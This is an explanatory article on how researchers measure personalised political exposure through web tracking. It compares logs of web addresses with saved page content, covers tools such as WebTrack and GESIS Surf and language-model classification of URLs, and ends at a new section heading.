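# Why studying personalised political exposure requires recording page content, not only web addresses

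## What a browsing record shows and what it leaves out

In web tracking, volunteers let software on their own devices record the websites they visit. Communication researchers and political scientists use it to find out which news people read, where else they run into politics online, and whether search engines and social media push them towards one political side. The guide *Analysis of web browsing data* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Stier and colleagues, 2024) defines the resulting browsing data as records of what one individual visited online using a browser, on a computer or a phone. The four research teams behind it had such records for over 14,000 participants in seven countries, covering 360 million visits.

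A browsing record is often just a list of web addresses and visit times. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about political exposure from such a list. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what is recorded when someone opens a page.

### From surveys to tracking

The older way to measure what people read is to ask them, but their answers are unreliable. People overstate how much news they follow, because following the news is respectable, and they forget much of what they read. According to *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, a study of Europe and the United States, recall is even harder online, where people switch between sites with little effort and often reach an article through a search engine or a social media post.

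In a survey that the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow ran after the 2016 US election, 15% of respondents remembered seeing the false news stories they were asked about, but 14% remembered stories the researchers had made up for the survey. *The Blind Spots of Measuring Online News Exposure*, by González-Bailón and Xenos, recounts this result and cites a meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, in which self-reported and logged media use were within 5% of each other in fewer than 10% of the studies.

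Then there is the sheer number of sources. A survey can ask about a few dozen outlets before respondents tire. González-Bailón and Xenos compared answers from the Reuters Institute's annual news survey with audience figures from the measurement company Comscore in nine countries. The 15 outlets they took from each survey made up only 8 to 12% of the news sources that people online used. (The surveys listed about 30 outlets, so the full lists would have covered perhaps twice that, which is still a small minority.)

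The comparison only partly favoured tracking. In most of the countries, the surveys gave smaller audience estimates than Comscore, but when González-Bailón and Xenos left out mobile phones, as most tracking studies do, Comscore's figures often fell below the survey ones. Comscore also counted visits to whole sites, so somebody who reads only the sports pages of the *New York Times* counts as a *New York Times* reader, but may reasonably say in a survey that they did not get news there. González-Bailón and Xenos suggest this as a possible reason for the gap. If they are right, some of what looks like bad memory in the surveys is due to Comscore's data not separating news pages from the rest of a site.

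### How a visit becomes data

The German social science institute GESIS describes how its own tracking tool works. A participant installs a browser plugin and enters a personal identifier, which starts the recording. When the participant goes to a new address, the plugin records the address under a pseudonymous ID and times the visit. When the participant leaves the page, the plugin sends this data to a research server, along with the page's HTML text (the code from which a browser draws a page). GESIS's newer software, which Ramirez, Mangold and Stier present in *GESIS Surf* (2026), also logs the page's title, each click, and scrolling, at most once a second.

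This kind of plugin is a browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser and can therefore save the page as the participant's browser displayed it. It works only in browsers that someone has written a version for, and mostly on desktops and laptops.

A proxy is a server that logs the traffic between the participant and the web. It works with more kinds of device, but it usually records little more than addresses, because most websites now encrypt their pages. *Automated Tracking Approaches for Studying Online Media Use* (Christner, Urman and colleagues, 2022) describes one academic proxy, Robin, that did record search results and personalised advertisements from encrypted pages. Ramirez and colleagues are therefore a little too strong in marking proxy tools as unable to capture content as the user saw it.

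For most academic studies, researchers buy data from commercial panels instead of using either tool directly. Market research firms such as YouGov or Netquest recruit the panel members, who agree to be tracked. The researchers buy mostly addresses, because page content costs much more.

### One evening at three levels of detail

Adam, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking*, sort tracking data into three levels of detail. Domain-level data contain only the site a person visited, such as spiegel.de, the site of a German news magazine. URL-level data contain the full address of each page. Content-level data contain what was on the page, usually as HTML code and text. Adam and colleagues built WebTrack, a browser extension that saves pages, so they have a stake in the matter.

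A URL-level log can contain very little information. GESIS's *webtrackR* (2025), a software package for analysing browsing data, requires only three columns: a participant ID, an address and a timestamp. The package derives nearly everything else from those. It trims the address to get the domain, and it subtracts each timestamp from the next to get the length of a visit. If a participant opens a page and goes to dinner, the time away counts as part of the visit unless the researcher sets a cutoff for long gaps. Researchers can trim a URL-level log to a domain-level one, but they can't recover the full addresses from the domains alone.

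Take an invented participant, P417, on an invented Tuesday evening. She searches Google for a party called the Civic Union, opens one news article, and then scrolls through her Facebook feed for a quarter of an hour. Her record looks like this at each level:

| Time | Domain level | URL level | What the content level adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19:02:10 | `google.com` | `google.com/search?q=civic+union` | The ten results in order, with headlines and snippets |
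| 19:02:41 | `dailypost.example` | `dailypost.example/politics/rent-cap-vote` | The article's text, including two quotations from the Civic Union's leader |
| 19:06:05 | `facebook.com` | `facebook.com` | The 40 posts that loaded, six of them about politics, two of those six from a gardening group |

From the domain column alone, a researcher can tell that P417 used a search engine, a news site and a social network. Researchers usually then compare the domains with a source list, which is a list of sites labelled in advance, for example as news or as left- or right-leaning. If the Daily Post is on the list, the researcher can record one news visit of three minutes and 24 seconds for P417, but cannot tell whether she read about rent or football. The Google and Facebook visits do not count as political news, even though she began one of them by typing a party's name.

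Adam and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Dvir-Gvirsman and colleagues, give the example of a right-wing speech carried by both a right-wing site and a public broadcaster's site. A domain-level analysis classes a visit to the speech as right-wing on the first site but as mainstream news on the second, even though the content is the same.

The full address of the article shows the section name and a few words of the headline, though many sites use a number instead. The full address of the search includes the query, after the question mark, so the researcher learns that P417 searched for the Civic Union. One of *webtrackR*'s standard cleaning functions removes everything from the question mark onwards, so running it on the search addresses deletes the party's name. But even the full address doesn't show the search results. It would be the same whether the party's own site or a story about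 its finances came first.

Recording the full address adds no information about what a Facebook feed contains, because everybody's feed has the same address, whether or not it is full of campaign videos. Melanie Magin, a media sociologist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, makes this point in *Why Data Tracking Provides a Much Less Accurate Picture of Media Exposure*. She concludes, with domain-level tools in mind, that surveys are probably far superior to tracking for studying Facebook. Full addresses provide slightly more information than she allows. A Facebook group or page has its own address, which appears in the log if P417 opens it, but posts that P417 only scrolls past are not recorded.

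A researcher could work out only part of P417's feed from the pages and groups that P417 follows. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and studied the posts from a sample of these. They cite Meta's reports that followed sources made up 30 to 40% of what people viewed in their feeds in 2021 and 2022, so they call what they measured "potential exposure", meaning the posts from which the feed could draw.

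Recording page content fills most of these gaps. A researcher with the saved pages can read the ten results, code the article for its topic and its slant (how far it leans to the left or right), and count the political posts, including the two from the gardening group that no source list would have caught. But the saved pages don't show whether P417 was paying attention. The tracker records a page even if it sits open in a background tab all evening. Magin writes that tracking measures "potential, not actual reception", and this applies to a saved page as much as to a logged address. Scroll records help somewhat, since a post far below where she stopped scrolling never reached her screen.

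Real datasets mix these levels of detail. GESIS designed the tracking of its own survey panel to save page content, but the data include the saved page for only 49.9% of visits, compared with 52.8% for the full address and 96.0% for the domain. The institute restricts what its plugin may keep from around 30,000 web hosts, including those used for banking, private messages and pornography. Participants can also switch on a private mode, in which the plugin records only that a visit happened.

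### Exposure and engagement

Here, exposure means what a page or feed displayed to a person, whether or not they clicked on it. Engagement means what the person clicked, opened, shared or reacted to. The literature uses both words loosely. González-Bailón and Xenos found that different published studies used "exposure" to mean opening a news address on a desktop computer, having a story appear in one's feed, or posting about the news oneself.

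Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) measured exposure and engagement separately in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. For exposure, a browser extension saved the Google result pages that appeared on participants' screens, and the researchers extracted the links from them. For overall engagement, they collected participants' browser histories, which are lists of visited addresses. They defined a "follow" as an engagement that comes after an exposure. In practice, they counted one whenever somebody visited a platform and then opened an address within the next minute. P417 opened her article 31 seconds after her search page, so under that rule her visit counts as a follow from Google.

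The place of browser history in that scheme matters because most tracking studies have something very like it as their only data, and many of them describe their results as findings about exposure. This imprecision makes little difference for P417's article. She chose to open it, which is engagement, and its text then appeared on her screen, which is exposure. A researcher can use the address to identify both. For the search page and the feed, the log records her decisions to search and to open Facebook, which are engagement. Her exposure was the ten results and 40 posts she then had in front of her, and the log includes only the one result she clicked.

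These are also the pages on which software selects and orders the items, as in a search ranking or a social media feed. This is called algorithmic curation. Personalisation is curation that gives different people different results because of data about them, such as what they clicked before. A search engine that ranked pages for "civic union" identically for the whole country would be curating without personalising.

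A saved copy of P417's result page records the outcome of Google's curation, but does not show whether Google personalised the page. To determine that, a researcher needs pages that other people got for the same query at about the same time, and must rule out other explanations for any differences, such as a news story breaking between searches. Christner and colleagues argue that researchers can study personalisation only if they extract the content during the visit, because a copy fetched later from the logged address is not the page that the software assembled for that user.

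### Why the difference matters for arguments about polarisation

Much of the interest in personalised political exposure comes from worry about political polarisation. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues explain in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (2022) that search engines and social networks have to sort an enormous supply of material, partly using similarity between friends, political affinity and what a person has viewed before. Scholars have speculated that this would make news diets more segregated and less likely to challenge what people already think.

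The worry has two versions, which people often confuse. People usually attribute echo chambers to users' own choices of sites, search terms and connections. They attribute filter bubbles to software that selects material based on past behaviour, which encourages more of the same behaviour and reinforces later selections. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 US elections, interprets existing evidence as showing that, at least for search engines, fears of filter bubbles are overstated and that search can widen the range of news sources people use.

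A list of visits is a poor way to tell the two versions apart. Robertson and colleagues point out that both predict much the same observable outcome, that partisans will see and select a lot of material that suits them. Suppose P417 votes for the Civic Union, and the article she opened was friendly to it. Her log would contain the same three addresses whether Google showed her ten friendly results and she took the first, or showed her nine hostile ones and she went down the page to a friendly tenth.

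## The case for recording pages as the user sees them

A saved copy of P417's result page would show which of those two evenings she had. Two papers make the fullest case for saving such copies. Christner and colleagues reviewed the tracking tools that researchers had built and explained why a list of addresses is not enough for studying personalisation. Adam and colleagues extended this criticism to tracking research in general, first in their preprint and then in the journal version, *Improving the Quality of Individual-Level Web Tracking* (Adam, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024). The two papers are not independent, since the review's four authors are also among the later paper's nine. Their group built WebTrack to do what both papers recommend.

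### The argument

Neither paper numbers its steps, but in order they are roughly these:

1. What people read online affects their attitudes and behaviour through its topics, the positions it presents and the way it frames them.
2. A label for a whole site is a poor description of the topics, positions and frames on any one of its pages.
3. Researchers who study exposure to political ideas should therefore classify the content of pages and not just their sources.
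4. On search engines, social media and other personalised services, two people who open the same address can get different pages.
5. A researcher who fetches such an address afterwards gets yet another page, because the software assembles it for the researcher's computer.
6. Researchers who study what software selected for a person should therefore save the page during that person's visit.

Step 3 is a claim about classification, and step 6 is a claim about capture.

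For the first premise, Adam and colleagues write that "the consequences of media exposure are also present at the content level". They cite no experiment, but an article attacking a rent cap would probably affect readers differently from one defending it, even if both ran in the Daily Post. The word "also" allows for the source having an effect too. For example, someone who distrusts public broadcasters may discount a speech she finds on a broadcaster's site but believe it elsewhere. This doesn't favour domain-level data, because a researcher who has the saved page normally has the site's name too.

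Site labels can include too much or too little. On P417's evening, the label "news" covers football as well as rent caps, and a source list misses the political posts in her feed. Adam and colleagues are especially concerned about the "long tail", the very many sites that each get few visits. How much these problems distort a study's results is an empirical question that the premise alone doesn't settle.

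The premises about personalised pages are easiest to check on P417's three addresses. Suppose a researcher fetches them the next morning. The article will probably have the same text. The Facebook address will return a login page or the researcher's own feed. The Google address will return a list of results for "civic union", but nothing about the list will show that it differs from the one P417 saw. This problem is harder to notice than a failed fetch, which leaves a visible gap in the data.

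A separate reason to save pages early is that some cannot be retrieved later. Adam and colleagues mention a 2020 study of vaccine information by Guess and colleagues, who could not retrieve a quarter of the pages afterwards. This can happen to any page, personalised or not, and researchers could reduce the loss by fetching pages sooner. However, fetching sooner would not recover the version of a page that was personalised for someone else.

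The claim about capture is narrower than the claim about classification because it covers only pages that differ between users. For an article that everyone gets in the same form, a copy that the researcher promptly downloads on their own computer would be enough, as far as this argument goes.

### Classifying content without capturing it, and the reverse

A study can follow one recommendation without the other. Newstracker, a tool that Kleppe and Otte presented in 2017, logged the addresses that participants requested. A separate program later visited the logged addresses that belonged to a list of news sites and extracted each article's title and main text, using templates the researchers had written for those sites. The researchers could then classify participants' reading by content. But Christner and colleagues describe the result as "content, but no personalization", because the text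 came from the program's visit rather than the participant's.

GESIS has published a browsing dataset as an addition to ALLBUS, the German general social survey. Binder explains in *Digitale Verhaltensdaten im ALLBUS* that 104 respondents let a browser plugin record the sites they visited and the content of the pages. Classification services then sorted the more than 300,000 visits by domain. Classifying by domain puts a newspaper's report on the rent cap in the same category as its football report, even when the plugin has recorded the content of the pages.

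Saving the page a user saw can be worthwhile even if the researcher labels its content crudely. A researcher with P417's saved result page could mark each of the ten linked sites as friendly or hostile to the Civic Union, without reading the articles, and still learn which sites Google had put at the top. A log of addresses can't provide that, however the researcher classifies the addresses. In a study of newspaper reading, by contrast, the text of the articles matters a great deal, but it may not matter whose computer fetched it.

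Adam and colleagues tested only the claim about classification. They tracked 1,185 people in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland for ten weeks in spring 2020 and compared three ways of finding political visits:

- counting every visit to a listed news site
- counting only the political pages on those sites
- counting political pages on every site in the data

A dictionary of political terms and politicians' names picked out the political pages. The count across all sites yielded the most political visits, far more than the count of political pages on news sites alone. However, both counts that used content relied on pages that WebTrack had saved, so the test could not show whether copies fetched afterwards would have given a different result. That would require comparing a saved copy and a fetched copy of the same visit.

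### Tracking depth and tracking width

Adam and colleagues judge tracking tools by five criteria, and two of these, tracking depth and tracking width, explain why they built a new one. Tracking depth is how much detail a tool records about each visit, from the domain alone to the page's content and what the person did with it. Tracking width is how many platforms and devices the tool covers.

The range of sites recorded depends a good deal on whether the researchers use an allow list or a deny list. With an allow list, the tool records only the sites they named in advance, while with a deny list it records everything except the named sites. An allow list protects privacy better, but it misses any fringe political blog that nobody on the research team has heard of. Such blogs were important to Adam and colleagues because they were studying populist radical-right attitudes.

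The academic trackers that Christner and colleagues reviewed compare as follows:

| Tracker | Method | What it records | Sites covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roxy (2012) | Proxy | Text of unencrypted pages | All except a deny list |
| Newstracker (2017) | Proxy | Addresses, with article text fetched afterwards | An allow list of news sites |
| Robin (2017) | Browser plugin that sends traffic through a proxy | News items, search results, personalised advertisements, likes and comments | An allow list |
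| Eule (2019) | Browser extension | Public Facebook posts, and clicks, likes and shares | Facebook |
| WebTrack (in development at the time) | Browser extension | The full code of pages, with filters for social media | All except a deny list |

When Menchen-Trevino and Karr released Roxy in 2012, it recorded page content across a wide range of sites. Participants could look through their browsing history and delete what they did not want to share. Roxy also ignored encrypted pages to protect participants' data. That was a modest restriction in 2012, but the original version now misses most of the web because most pages are encrypted. Eule, by Haim and Nienierza, records each public post that a participant views on Facebook, including its links, images and number of likes, but it does not work on other sites.

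Robin is evidence against the view that only a browser extension can record pages as the user sees them. Bodo and colleagues designed it to study personalised information, and it met Christner and colleagues' requirement of extracting the content during the visit. However, its coverage was narrow because it recorded only sites on an allow list. Its developers had not released the code when Christner and colleagues wrote their review, so other researchers could not readily reuse it.

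### How WebTrack saves a page

If P417 had joined the 2020 study, she would have added WebTrack to Chrome or Firefox and logged in with the ID that the research team gave her. On a shared computer, the login helps keep household members who have not agreed to take part out of the data. It also lets the researchers match each person's browsing to their survey answers.

Once a participant is logged in, allow or deny lists determine what WebTrack may record. In the 2020 study, the team used a deny list that covered banks, insurance companies, medical services, pornography, online shops, and email and messaging services. A team with a narrower question can use an allow list instead. Researchers can also choose, for each site, whether WebTrack records only the domain, the full address or the whole page.

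If the lists permit a page, the extension copies the HTML that appears in the browser. This is called screen-scraping, although the extension copies the page's code rather than a picture of the screen. The code can include the addresses of images and videos. On social media, WebTrack also records whether the participant liked, reposted or commented on anything. It takes one snapshot per visit, so it can miss later changes to the page.

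Social media pages go through an extra set of filters because they contain the words of people who never agreed to take part. On Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, the filters remove usernames, private messages, and posts or channels that are not public. Such filters find the right parts of a page by following a path through its HTML. When Facebook changes its layout, the path may lead to the wrong place or to nothing, and somebody has to rewrite it.

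The filters also leave the saved feed incomplete. If 15 of the 40 posts on P417's screen came from friends who share only with friends, the researchers should receive the other 25. They could still study which public posts Facebook selected for her, but not what share of her whole feed was political. An angry post about the election that her uncle shared only with friends would be missing. The filters remove these posts deliberately to protect privacy, but this weakens the claim to record pages "as the user sees them" for social media feeds, where the argument for capturing content is strongest.

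WebTrack then sends the data over an encrypted connection to the project's server, which keeps it in encrypted storage. The browsing data and the survey data have different IDs, and only the project's leaders hold the table that links them.

P417 can interrupt all this by switching on private mode, and WebTrack then sends her reminders to switch it off. If she logs out, the extension is inactive until she enters her ID again.

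### Why the group rejected proxies and screen recording

Proxies would have let the group cover more of participants' browsing, since WebTrack runs only in two desktop browsers, but most proxies don't record page content. The only publicly available exception was Roxy, which could record only unencrypted pages. Christner and colleagues add that proxies are hard to build and that Roxy and Newstracker were fairly complicated for participants to install. These objections are practical, and Robin is evidence that a team with enough technical skill could get round at least some of them.

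Screen recording software, which films the screen or takes a picture of it every few seconds, misses very little. It can therefore also record private messages, emails and bank details in any program the participant opens. Adam and colleagues thought this too intrusive and expected it to make recruiting participants harder. A browser extension records only within the browser, where the researchers can exclude whole sites before any data leave the computer.

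For phones, Christner and colleagues recommend a different method, screen recording, because it was the only one they found that covers everything people see inside apps. They prefer a tool by Krieter that analyses the recordings on the phone and sends the researchers only non-sensitive logs. A tool by Reeves and colleagues sends encrypted screenshots to a university server, which exposes participants to more harm if someone breaks in.

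Adam and colleagues also decided against building imitation news sites or social networks for participants to use. Such a platform gives researchers full control over what appears on the page, but people have to change their habits to use it, so the study no longer records what they ordinarily see.

### What the argument does not claim

Adam and colleagues write that the new methods for recording page content "are not necessary for answering all research questions", but that they matter for studies of topics, actors or frames and for studies of politics outside the news. A researcher measuring how often people visit news sites can work from a list of those sites. Saving every page for such a study would violate one of the paper's own criteria, data minimisation, which means that researchers should collect only what their question requires.

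Christner and colleagues also suggest that if a team can answer its question with purchased web-address data or with browser histories that participants hand over, this may be the better choice because it saves resources. They make exceptions for questions about personalisation and about news that people come across by accident on social media.

Adam and colleagues also doubt that tracking should be used as a "gold standard" for judging survey answers. They regard tracking data that fall short in depth or width as one more imperfect measure of what people see online. WebTrack's own data fit that description because they leave out phones.

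### How GESIS runs the tool now

The group transferred WebTrack to GESIS in 2021. The code is public, but its licence allows only non-commercial academic use and requires users to publish any code they build on it. GESIS's *WebTrack* (2024), the page that accompanies the code, warns that the tool depended on an older version of Chrome's rules for extensions, which Google was due to replace in June 2024, and that GESIS would not adapt the tool to the new version. The institute's current plugin, GESIS Surf, runs in Chrome, Firefox and Edge.

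GESIS has also moved from short studies to continuous tracking. *GESIS Panel.dbd Core Study Module* (Piepenburg, Mangold and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of the institute's survey panel took part in two 60-day rounds in 2023, and that GESIS began recruiting for permanent tracking in 2024. According to the GESIS documentation, participants get €5 for installing the plugin within two weeks and another €5 for each month with at least 15 active days. The documentation also mentions three levels of restriction for sites on the blocklist, continuing WebTrack's idea of setting the depth of recording site by site.

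GESIS's *Call for Research Proposals*, which invited projects for 2026, put the panel at around 7,000 people, about 700 of whom were tracked continuously. Academics could add up to five minutes of their own survey questions for free and link the answers to the browsing data. About half the panel came from probability samples, which are drawn at random from a known population. Adam and colleagues had complained that they knew of no tracking study with such a sample, so the panel partly addresses that criticism, which was unrelated to page content.

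GESIS Surf covers some things that barely existed when the group designed WebTrack. According to the privacy notice for participants in one GESIS study, the recording can include Google searches, conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the time spent watching videos. A chatbot's answer raises the same difficulty as a search page or a feed, because the software generates it for one user on one occasion, and a researcher who later opens the chatbot's address will not find it there.

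Other researchers can use the saved pages only under certain conditions. GESIS (2025) released survey and tracking data from the 2024 European election campaign, but access requires written authorisation that names the user and the purpose. For teaching, GESIS offers a simplified file from the same collection that identifies the sites people visited but omits the full addresses and all page content.

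## The case for working with addresses and fetching pages later

Most tracking studies still count visits to sources, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge, and never save a page. Researchers classify the visits from a log of addresses. If they need an article's text, they download it afterwards on their own computers. Low cost is only one reason to work this way. Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues (2024) collected saved pages through GESIS's plugin for *Beyond time delays*, yet even they recommend considering what the addresses can provide before analysing any content.

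### Why researchers prefer address logs

A commercial panel is already running when a researcher thinks of a question, or when a government unexpectedly falls. A team that wants page content usually has to find participants and persuade them to install an extension. When Ulloa and colleagues did this in Germany in 2023, offering up to 45 euros, 227 of the 637 people they invited in the first round took part. (Plenty of people presumably refuse to join commercial panels too, but the researcher who buys the data never meets them.)

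Panels can also cover more devices. Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Link*, had logs from the computers, phones and tablets of 1,933 people in France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the US. WebTrack's 2020 study covered only desktop browsing in two countries.

An address log intrudes less than saved pages do, since it contains no private messages and no posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Ulloa and colleagues accept that saving pages raises privacy concerns that may put people off joining a study, and that it requires a more complex technical set-up. But addresses can also reveal private details, as P417's search address does by including the name of the party she looked up. Ulloa and colleagues warn that browsing histories can contain personal information, so researchers need participants' consent before they send addresses to a commercial scraping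 service.

Address logs are easier to share and compare than saved pages because their formats are similar. A researcher can run the same *webtrackR* code on logs from different companies. The advantage is largest when the logs contain only domains. GESIS's simplified teaching file omits both full addresses and pages, which suggests that the institute considers both too sensitive to share freely.

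### When the outlet is what researchers want to study

Many questions are about outlets, such as how many people visit hyperpartisan sites, whether left-wing and right-wing voters use any of the same newspapers, and who avoids news sites altogether. To answer these in Germany, researchers can use a list that Stier and colleagues published in 2020, which sorts 679 news domains into types such as public broadcasters, tabloids and hyperpartisan outlets.

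Classifying the content could even hide differences between sites that a researcher wants to study. Suppose the Daily Post and the Civic Union's own site carry the same news agency report on the rent cap. A content classifier would give visits to the two copies the same label, but a researcher who wants to know whether the party's voters prefer its own site to a newspaper has to keep them apart. Adam and colleagues use a right-wing speech as an example against domain-level data, because it would be labelled differently on a right-wing site and on a public broadcaster's site. Those different labels are a mistake in a study of what people read, but they are correct in a study of where people read it.

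This argument assumes that people choose their outlets. Ulloa and colleagues cite research showing that online readers often do not know which outlet they are reading. If P417 clicked the top search result without looking at the site's name, her visit is weak evidence that she likes the Daily Post. A researcher can partly allow for this by checking the log to see whether the previous address was a search engine or the newspaper's homepage, but this does not correct errors in the source lists.

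### Inferring the topic from an address

Researchers look at the path, the part of the address after the domain, to find out what an article was about. The path of P417's article is `/politics/rent-cap-vote`. Publishers often include descriptive words like these because they help search engines index the page.

Ulloa and colleagues searched the URL paths of 34,108 visits to German news articles for keywords such as section names, and sorted the articles into 16 categories that could overlap. This gave 89.04% of the articles at least one category, but the figure doesn't measure whether the categories were correct. One category was generic and indicated only main news. Without it, 75.46% of the articles had a category.

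They had already used the form of the addresses to separate articles from section pages, live blogs and the like. An article's path usually ends in a headline joined by dashes or in a long number. One of the researchers checked 1,005 addresses by hand. Of those that the rules had marked as articles, 92.7% were articles (this is the precision), and the rules had found 94.8% of all the articles (the recall). Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

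F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Here it was 0.937, so the address alone is nearly enough for this simple task.

Section names are less useful in other collections. Hagar (2026), in *Topic Classification of News Articles from URLs Alone*, manually assigned topics to the 250 most common section names in each of two collections. Those names covered 61.1% of the addresses in a set of Brazilian articles, but only 16.8% in a set from 10,925 news sites, where the most common "sections" were words like "news", "article" and "story".

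Researchers can also use the section names in web addresses to train a classifier. *URLs Can Facilitate Machine Learning Classification of News Stories Across Languages* (2023) proposes using a section such as `nytimes.com/politics/` as the label for the articles in it, so that researchers don't have to code training examples by hand in every language.

When an address has no useful section name, the headline words in it can still indicate the subject. The crudest method is to check them against a dictionary of political terms. For French addresses, Martinez-Serra and colleagues list the search terms `polit`, `democra` and `elections`. A similar English list would match the address of P417's article because of its section name. If the path were only `/rent-cap-vote`, the list would not match it, although anyone who follows politics would recognise the subject.

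### Language models that read only the address

A language model might recognise it too. Martinez-Serra and colleagues gave six models the path of a news address and asked them to label it political or non-political, or to skip it if the path was empty or too vague. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models from Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma), Mistral, Alibaba (QwQ) and DeepSeek. They also classified the articles' text.

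The benchmark was a random sample of 1,140 visits to news sites. Two people coded each one separately, and a third settled their disagreements, which were mostly about the economy, health and education.

With the full text, Gemma agreed with the human coders most often, closely followed by Mistral and GPT-4o. Rates of agreement were similar with addresses alone. GPT-4o still separated political from non-political visits well, but other models became less reliable. Llama, one of the smaller and older models, labelled too many visits as political in both tests, whereas the dictionary labelled too few.

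Martinez-Serra and colleagues conclude that addresses are an effective and cheap substitute for text. They also report that the models labelled about the same share of visits as political from the addresses as from the text. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that wrongly adds one political visit for every one it misses will still get the total right. The labels for individual visits often differed between addresses and text, even for the better models. These differences may not matter for estimating how much political news a country reads, but they matter more for linking each person's reading to their political knowledge. Martinez-Serra and colleagues warn that if a model labels many non-political visits as political, the effect of political news on knowledge may look smaller than it is.

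These were the models available at their supercomputing centre in April 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but no model can work out a headline from an address that contains only a number.

In Hagar's tests, how well a model could identify an article's topic from its address depended on the address's wording. Hagar trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on paths from articles whose topics were known, and tested it on paths not used in training. Its F1 score was 0.80 for 14 topics on HuffPost, 0.93 for four topics across the 10,925 news sites, and 0.96 for seven topics in the Brazilian set. The score for HuffPost's politics stories was 0.89, even though HuffPost's addresses contain no section names. The score fell to 0.41 for addresses made up mainly of numbers or codes, but these were only 1.1% of the addresses from the 10,925 sites.

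Hagar presents working from addresses as equal to or better than conventional methods that need the article's text. However, the comparison used only headlines, subtitles and short excerpts, not full articles. The path in an address is often a shortened copy of the headline, so it isn't surprising that the two approaches do about equally well.

All these tests are also about topics. A model can infer from `/politics/rent-cap-vote` that P417 read about a vote on rents, but not whether the article attacked the rent cap or that it quoted the Civic Union's leader twice. A headline sometimes hints at slant or framing, but researchers who study these generally need the text.

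### Finding rare topics in a whole browsing history

Political pages are easy to find on news sites. In the sample used by Martinez-Serra and colleagues, human coders labelled more visits as political than not. Pages about any one political issue are very rare in a complete browsing history, which makes them much harder to find.

Schelb, Ulloa and Spitz (2024), in *Assessing In-context Learning and Fine-tuning for Topic Classification of German Web Data*, worked with the histories of 1,228 members of a commercial panel. An experiment had asked these people to inform themselves about three German policies, on child poverty, renewable energy and cannabis. The researchers trained eight language models to recognise relevant pages, either from the address alone or from the address together with text that they had scraped. They then tested the models on a small balanced set, with as many relevant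 pages as irrelevant ones, and on a large set in which relevant pages were about as rare as in real browsing. The average F1 scores were:

| Policy | Balanced: address only | Balanced: address and text | Realistic: address only | Realistic: address and text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child poverty | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Renewable energy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Cannabis | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

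The collapse is mostly due to how rare relevant pages are. For child poverty, the realistic set had 67 relevant pages out of 56,975. A classifier that found all 67 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 569 false alarms. Only about one in ten of the pages it flagged would be relevant, and its F1 would be 0.19.

Adding page text helped a lot for child poverty, a little for energy, and not at all for cannabis. Schelb and colleagues suggest that pages about cannabis tend to have very telling words in their addresses. But the annotators had labelled pages from their addresses without reading them, which may have favoured the classifiers that used only addresses. The scraper also could not run JavaScript, which many sites use to load their content, so some of the text it collected was an error message. So these scores don't show how well a classifier would do with pages saved in participants'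 own browsers.

Schelb and colleagues call addresses alone an "adequate" baseline when page content is unavailable. That seems fair for cannabis. But nearly everything the classifier flagged for the other two policies was irrelevant, so a researcher would have to check the results by hand or first narrow the log to news sites.

### Fetching the page afterwards

When the address is not enough, the researcher can fetch the page. The usual procedure has three steps:

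1. **Fetch.** A program requests each logged address from the website's server and stores the HTML that comes back. Ulloa and colleagues spread their requests over time, and for one of their two programs they varied the browser signature that it sent, so that websites would be less likely to block it.
2. **Strip.** Another program removes the menus, adverts and footers and keeps the article's main text. This matters for accuracy. When Schelb and colleagues examined 300 passages that their best model had misclassified, 52 were leftovers such as navigation menus and cookie banners.
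3. **Classify.** A classifier then labels the text. Martinez-Serra and colleagues, largely following a method by Stier and colleagues, first used a short dictionary to find addresses that might be political. They scraped those pages and hand-coded about 200 political and 200 non-political articles per country. With these they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word appears in the two groups, and they then scraped the remaining articles.

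Researchers mostly do this with news articles, because they expect these to stay the same. Ulloa and colleagues explain that journalists should check an article carefully before publication, so the outlet should rarely need to rewrite or delete it, whereas a homepage or a list of the latest political stories changes all the time. An article is also usually about one topic, which makes it easy to label. If the adverts and recommended stories around it differ between readers, the second step is supposed to remove them.

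Even if an article doesn't change, the researcher's computer may not be able to fetch it later. When Ulloa and colleagues tested the procedure, paywalls and logins caused more trouble than edits did.

Fetching pages later lets researchers use the addresses to pick out the few thousand articles that matter and leave the rest, which is less intrusive than saving every page in case it turns out to be relevant. However, fetching later is getting harder. Hagar notes that news publishers have tightened their rules on scraping because companies were collecting text to train language models, so some scraping for research that used to be allowed may no longer be. Hagar sees this as a reason to rely on addresses alone.

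### Search results and feeds

The researchers who argue for working with addresses do not claim that their case covers pages assembled for one user. Martinez-Serra and colleagues tested only visits to news sites. Their instructions would require a model to skip P417's visit to `facebook.com` because the path is empty. The path of her Google search is `/search`, which does not include her search term. Schelb and colleagues also gave their classifiers the part of the address after the question mark, which would have included "civic union" but not the search results.

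Fetching these pages later does not help either. Schelb and colleagues list search engines among the pages that are hard to scrape, and Ulloa and colleagues write that researchers need other ways to collect social media feeds.

A researcher can still see from the log where people went next. *webtrackR* can flag visits that came from a social media platform. If P417 had opened an article from her feed, the researcher could have counted it as news she reached through Facebook.

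## The case for test accounts, platform data and data donation

Researchers can also study curation without tracking anyone's browsing. They can send scripted users to a platform and save what it shows them, get the company's own records, or ask people to share the files the company holds on them. Someone who prefers these methods can agree with all of Adam and colleagues' criticisms of address logs and still see no need for volunteers with a browser extension.

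### How test accounts isolate one trait

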